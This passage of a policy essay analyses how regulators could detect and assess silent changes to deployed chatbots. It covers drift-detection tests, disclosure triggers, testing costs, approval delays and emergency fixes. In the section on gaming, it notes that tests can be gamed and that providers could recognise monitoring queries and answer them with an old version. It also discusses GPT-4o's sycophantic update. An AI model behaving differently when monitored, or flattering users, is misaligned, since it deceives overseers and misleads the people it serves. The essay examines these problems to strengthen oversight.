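The 0.90 is not an error rate; the numbers of false alarms and missed changes depend on how large a difference the tester requires. The paper gives formulas for the error rates of a simple version of the test, which raises an alarm if a word appears in one set of answers and not in the other. When two words are exactly tied, checking one prompt with three new answers gives a false alarm up to 25% of the time, because all three answers can be the same word. Ten new answers reduce this to about 0.2%. If the tie has broken, the test will almost never miss it, because the 50 earlier answers will nearly always include both words.

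To limit false alarms in a live trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers counted only shifts with at least four stable days on either side. They found eight such shifts in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection on 29 January from a Mistral model to an entirely different and larger one. Without similar records for the other seven, nobody can calculate how often the method was wrong in practice.

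These methods are much better at detecting a change than at explaining it. A new compiler and a new personality could trigger the same detection. Methods that look only at the first token can also miss a change that mainly affects the length of answers. The methods also need an API, but most people use a chatbot's website or app, where they can't set the temperature or see probabilities. The trial with tied words excluded endpoints that counted a one-letter message as more than ten tokens, which would tend to leave out services that add their own instructions.

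A sensible arrangement would use the cheap tests to flag possible changes, then follow each flag with a slower comparison of behaviour, including sycophancy. For consumer chatbots, a regulator would also need permission to run a fixed set of questions through the product the public uses.

### The three triggers and their duties

Detecting a change does not settle what the company should then have to do. Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers each carry a different duty.

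| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks or in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a review of the provider's legal classification |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Updated documentation |
| Component | A modified system prompt, filter, search source, tool, routing rule, reasoning budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | An entry in a disclosure log within a fixed period |

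The component trigger would have covered Replika's new filter, the Grok edits and Anthropic's lower effort default in Claude Code. It would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because its list does not include the model's weights. That update might well have set off the drift trigger if the test prompts had included people asking for an opinion of their own conduct, but then OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation.

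Only the capability trigger leads to a new evaluation, and even that evaluation does not clearly have to finish before release. The proposal would need only small changes. Abraham and Bucknall already count a change in refusals, which are a behaviour rather than an ability, as grounds for re-evaluation, so a large rise in unjustified agreement could be another ground. The company would also have to run the tests before release. Otherwise, it would not learn that it owed an assessment until people were already using the new version.

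### Gaming the tests and counting the edits

Abraham and Bucknall accept that companies could do well on the chosen tests while their models drifted in other ways. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, and say this would reduce the problem but not remove it. Private tests also don't stay private indefinitely, because a company can read whatever outsiders send to its model.

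A company could also recognise the monitors' requests and answer them with the old version. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the company, because inconsistencies would probably appear elsewhere and damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for large companies with many customers, but weaker for a small host that few people check.

Thresholds give companies a reason to split a large change into small steps. The FDA prevents this by comparing each new version with the last one it cleared. Companies could also fill the log with vague entries like "improved responses", so the rule would have to require the old and new text of any changed prompt and the old and new value of any changed setting.

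It is harder to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much. Abraham and Bucknall say this depends on value judgements and that they don't try to settle it, but most of the dispute over changes in manner is about this question. A drift threshold that treats all differences in wording alike could be set off by a new preference for bullet points and miss a small rise in flattery that affects people much more. The proposal also applies poorly to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can modify it without the developer's knowledge.

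The component trigger has no threshold, so correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would require an entry. Abraham and Bucknall don't estimate how many entries this would produce. A company with ten chatbot products that edited each prompt twice a week would make 1,040 entries a year, not counting prompt variants in A/B tests. Few users would read such a log, and those who did could easily miss an important entry among the trivial ones.

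That objection is a good reason not to notify users of every edit, but a weaker reason not to keep the log. Software can automatically record the old text, the new text, the time and the approver. Nobody has to read the entries until something goes wrong, and then an investigator can use them to match a change in behaviour to a particular edit.

The vehicle rules offer a way to handle the volume of updates. Makers must record every update, but one notice can cover a group of similar updates, and only those that affect an approval go back to the authority. Makers can also give the authority sensitive technical information in confidence. A chatbot company could do the same with the parts of a prompt or filter that would help people get round its safeguards, and publish the rest.

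## What assessment before release costs in speed

Logging a prompt edit takes a company almost no time or money, but assessing one takes time, and waiting for an outsider's approval can take much longer. The company has to run the tests and pay the staff who design and check them, and users go without improvements and fixes while a change awaits approval. Some of these burdens are tiny, but others could stop a company from updating its chatbot at anything like its present pace.

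### How long the tests take

Suppose a chatbot gives a sycophantic reply to 10% of a company's test messages, and the company wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 11%. By the usual standard, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of replies needed from each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

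where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or just under 15,000.

If the company's servers produce five replies a second, both versions can finish replying in 100 minutes. Checking the AI grader takes longer, because a person who spends two minutes on each of 1,000 graded replies needs about 33 hours. The replies also have to be independent, so the company can't write 100 questions and ask each one 150 times. Writing thousands of varied questions is slow, though the company can reuse many of them for later updates.

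Measuring how a change affects people can be slow even when recruiting them is quick. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.1², or about 1,600 users in each group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could have found 3,200 volunteers in a day. But if the effect takes a month to appear, the trial takes at least a month, however many people join.

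| What the company wants to detect | Needed for each version | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies rising from 10% to 15% | About 700 replies | Writing questions and checking grades |
| Sycophantic replies rising from 10% to 11% | About 15,000 replies | The same |
| An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on users | About 1,600 users | Waiting for the effect to appear |
| A serious harm rising from 1 to 2 users in 10,000 | About 235,000 users | Waiting, and finding out who was harmed |

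The test in the last row hardly takes place before release, since 235,000 people would already be using the new version. For rare harms, companies have to rely on checks that don't involve users before release and on monitoring afterwards.

### The queue for approval

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about 350 days, or about one every 70 days. If a regulator had reviewed them one at a time and taken 90 days over each, the reviews would have taken 450 days. Updates would have arrived faster than the regulator could review them, so the delays would have grown.

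| Length of each review | Five reviews in series | Delay to the first update | Delay to the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 150 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 450 days | 90 days | 170 days |
| 141 days | 705 days | 141 days | 425 days |

A regulator with more staff could review several updates at once. This would end the queue, but each update would still take 90 days to review, and the company would be building its next version before it knew whether the last one had passed. If updates were reviewed one at a time, only three reviews would fit into 350 days, so the company could instead combine its changes into fewer updates. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI thinks GPT-4o's flattery came from several changes acting together.

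The 141 days in the table is the average time to a decision on the 510(k)s that the FDA received in fiscal year 2025. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows that applications spent about 76 of those days with the agency and the rest with companies answering its questions. A fifth of decisions took 60 days or less, and a fifth took at least 237. MedTech Dive (2026) cites an analyst's estimate of 156 days for clearances in the first half of 2026. The 141-day and 156-day figures both include entirely new devices, so they may overstate the wait for a modified one.

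The FDA has a faster route, called a real-time supplement, for minor changes to the highest-risk medical devices. It decided all but one of 271 such applications from fiscal year 2025 within its target of 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. A regulator could meet this target and still fall behind a chatbot that changed every 70 days.

### The argument over GPT-5.6

A government review of an AI model can be quick. In June 2026 the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a testing centre in the Commerce Department then examined GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to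 answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, two weeks after the request was first reported.

This review covered the security of one flagship release, not the model's personality. A regulator that had to review every personality update from every company could not give each one as much attention.

OpenAI objected even to this delay. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes its statement that limiting access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others who need them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued more broadly that the way to win the AI race was to favour innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

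In May 2025, days after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, Sam Altman told the US Senate that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Tech Policy Press, *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*). By September 2026 he was calling the government's review of another model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). That review was voluntary and concerned a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so Altman may still oppose a general legal duty. But OpenAI has been through vetting and kept releasing models, which makes it harder to believe that any vetting before release would be a disaster.

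Senator Richard Blumenthal said in 2023 that the law should require AI companies to test their systems and disclose known risks before release, Fortune (2023) reports. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is one of the best arguments for assessing minor updates. In the same account, OpenAI says it expects its tests to lag behind what it learns in practice, especially about subtle changes in tone. This is a good argument against waiting too long, because beyond some point more testing before release may teach a company very little.

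### Improvements that arrive late

Delaying a good update also harms people. OpenAI said its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by at least 65%. Suppose the old model had been giving 1,000 such replies a day. Delaying the update by two days for assessment would have led to at least 1,300 avoidable unsatisfactory replies, and a 90-day delay would have led to at least 58,500.

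Whether assessment is worth the delay depends on how long a bad update would otherwise last. If four of five updates are good, and a 14-day assessment of each always catches the bad one, users lose 4 × 14 = 56 days of improvement. If the company would have noticed the fault and rolled it back after five days, roughly as in April 2025, assessment is worthwhile only if the bad update does more than 11 times as much harm in a day as a good one does good. The table gives this break-even ratio for other cases, ignoring any time updates spend waiting to be assessed.

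| Length of assessment | Days of improvement lost | Ratio if the fault would last 5 days | Ratio if it would last 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 8 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 14 days | 56 | 11.2 | 0.56 |
| 90 days | 360 | 72 | 3.6 |

A real assessment would miss some faults, and one that caught only half of them would double every ratio. Some updates would also do more good than others. Still, the comparison is a reason to keep assessments short and aim them at faults that users would be slow to notice, such as a moderate rise in sycophancy.

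### Staff, and the advantage to large firms

Much of the work of assessing a change is the same whether a chatbot has a thousand users or a billion. If each assessment takes 200 hours of staff time, five a year take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one full-time job. That would take up nearly 6% of staff time at a company with ten employees, but about 0.01% at a company with 5,000. The small company may also have too few users for a trial. With 3,000 users, it could not fill two groups of 1,600 even if everyone agreed to take part.

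Imposing the same duty on every company would favour the largest, which already have test sets, graders and lawyers. Exempting companies below a certain number of users would remove most of this advantage, but it would also exempt a small companion app whose users are unusually attached to it. A lighter duty might be fairer for such apps. Their makers could use a shared public set of test questions instead of each writing their own.

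### Whether outside approval prevents failures

The best-known research on approval and speed comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a programme, now part of Google, that studies how organisations build and release software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports its 2019 finding that companies delivered software more slowly if they required approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee outside the team. DORA also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends approval by a colleague on the team, supported by automated tests.

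*Accelerate*, an earlier book by the programme's founders, put it more strongly. A passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from faults, but not with the failure rate, and that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

That last phrase is stronger than the method can support. DORA surveys people who work with software, so its findings are correlations between the practices and results they report for their own organisations. A company may add an approval board because it has had bad failures, which would hide any benefit the board brings. DORA's "external" reviewers are also outside the team but usually inside the company, and the failures it counts are things like outages. A committee that is useless at spotting bugs may still be able to ask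 why nobody has tested a new persona on lonely users.

DORA's explanation of the harm is more persuasive than the correlation. Slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches, and DORA says its data support this.

For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Of all the changes, 1.6% caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for changes the firms classed as major, even though these generally got more scrutiny. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems.

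The boards may still have prevented some failures. Major changes are more complicated, so they might have failed even more often without review, and teams may prepare better when they know a board will question them. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. This is some evidence for review, though firms that keep the same arrangements that long may simply be better run.

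The FDA refused 20 of the 271 real-time supplements, about 7%, as not approvable in the form submitted. Nobody knows how many of those 20 changes would have hurt a patient, but the refusals show that FDA reviewers do stop some changes, unlike a board that has never rejected one.

Software companies have had more measurable success by choosing which changes to examine. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every code change by how likely it is to cause an incident. The paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that later cause incidents. The wider system reviewed some changes automatically, and these led to incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But Meta had selected them because they looked safe, so the comparison does not show that automatic review is better than human review.

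If a scoring model worked equally well for chatbots, a company that made 1,040 prompt edits a year would have to examine 104 of them, or two a week. If ten of the 1,040 were harmful, the company would catch about six. Such a model would be difficult to build because no company has published a record of harmful changes in a chatbot's manner comparable to the long record of incidents that Meta could train on. The size of an edit would be a bad substitute, since Grok's worst prompt edits were only a few lines long. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) found that at Amazon's Prime Video the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor of risk, and that code complexity was a much better one.

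### Urgent fixes

If a law had required a 90-day review of every prompt edit, with no exemptions, OpenAI's stopgap patch to GPT-4o's system prompt on 27 April 2025 would have had to wait until 26 July. An exemption limited to restoring earlier versions would not have covered the patch.

Whether emergency fixes need an exemption depends on what the rule requires. DORA advises companies to make their normal process quick enough to use in an emergency, which is realistic for automatic tests. If OpenAI had had a sycophancy test ready, it could have collected 700 replies with the patch and 700 without it in under five minutes, at five replies a second. Outside approval and trials with users can never be that fast, so emergency fixes need to be exempt from those.

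An exemption can list acceptable reasons. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a study of releases at Meta, describes such a list, used when the company froze risky code changes. Developers could rewrite a blocked change to make it safer, wait for the freeze to end, or give one of a set of standard reasons, which a manager could accept. The weakness of any such list is that people learn which reason to give. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes in the FCA's sample, but some firms put almost 20% of theirs in that category.

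However, about 1.5% of emergency changes in that sample caused a new incident, which was no higher than the rate for other changes. The FCA warns that this may be partly because an incident was often already open, so staff did not record another. The figure is still mild evidence that a fix can be released quickly without adding risk.

Companies would have less reason to misuse the emergency label if emergency fixes were still assessed after release. A company could release the fix at once, record the harm it was meant to stop, and complete the ordinary assessment within, say, seven days. A fine would be a better penalty for missing the deadline than making the fix expire, because removing a fix such as a safety filter would endanger users.

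As a general policy, review after release is much weaker than assessment before it. Users meet the change before anyone has studied it, and they may become attached to a new persona that the company then has to withdraw. Late intervention also disrupts people who rely on the product. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision partly because it came after release and created "uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere". Review afterwards suits a narrow fix to a known fault, where waiting is clearly worse.

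### Cheaper substitutes

Companies could protect users in other ways that delay releases less, and each would deal with part of the problem.

| Substitute | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Surprise, and some misplaced trust | Effects the company has not found |
| Fixed versions | Sudden replacement of a model | Changed filters and routing; faults in the old version |
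| Longer staged rollout | Effects that take weeks to appear | Anything the company doesn't measure |
| Automatic rollback | Sharp changes in a measured behaviour | Slow effects, and grief over a lost persona |
| Testing by business customers | Failures in a particular task | Effects on members of the public |

Notifying users delays a release the least. Microsoft's design guideline *Notify users about changes* advises telling people about major model updates so that they can "recalibrate their expectations". It adds that an update can make a model worse in some areas even when it improves the model overall.

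A customer can stay on a fixed version until the provider retires it, and sometimes longer through another host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Most people who use a chatbot app can't choose to keep an old version. Customers who do keep one also keep its faults, so someone who had stayed on the flattering version of GPT-4o would have missed the correction.

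Longer staged rollouts would help more if companies made the early stages smaller. One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been five million people, far more than most trials need. A company that size could give a new persona to 0.001% of its users, or 5,000 people, for a month. With a comparison group of the same size, it could detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, provided that it asked both groups about their feelings and decisions and didn't just count thumbs-up ratings.

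Automatic rollback can act faster than a committee, but false alarms limit how sensitive it can be. If a company monitors 20 independent measures, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, an unchanged model has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one alarm that day. Making the alarms less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the system would take longer to detect a small rise in sycophancy. In a companion app, each mistaken rollback would also be another sudden change in the companion's personality.

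Business customers can test for things that a model's provider would not think of. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that customers write down what a model must do in their own product, test each kind of risk separately, and reject any update that fails. In a small trial with seven Claude models and 25 programming prompts, they found that code for handling passwords stayed fairly stable between versions, but the models often broke strict formatting rules. One database function passed every test one day and failed a security check the next, although the model's name had not changed. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change but accept that ordinary randomness can produce the same result.

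Such testing depends on the provider's cooperation. A customer cannot refuse an update to a model already in use, and many providers' terms may forbid benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall suggest legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, but only for auditing, governance or academic research, so a company testing a model for its own product might not qualify. Many customers wouldn't run the tests anyway. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track changes made by their outside suppliers, even though such changes caused more than a fifth of the incidents at those suppliers.

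A bank that tests a chatbot update before adopting it is partly protecting itself. It will probably find out whether the new version miscalculates interest, but it has little reason to check whether the model has started telling people that they are right to leave their husbands. Users of a consumer chatbot have no business customer to test updates for them, so the provider is often the only party that can compare the two versions for changes in manner before release.
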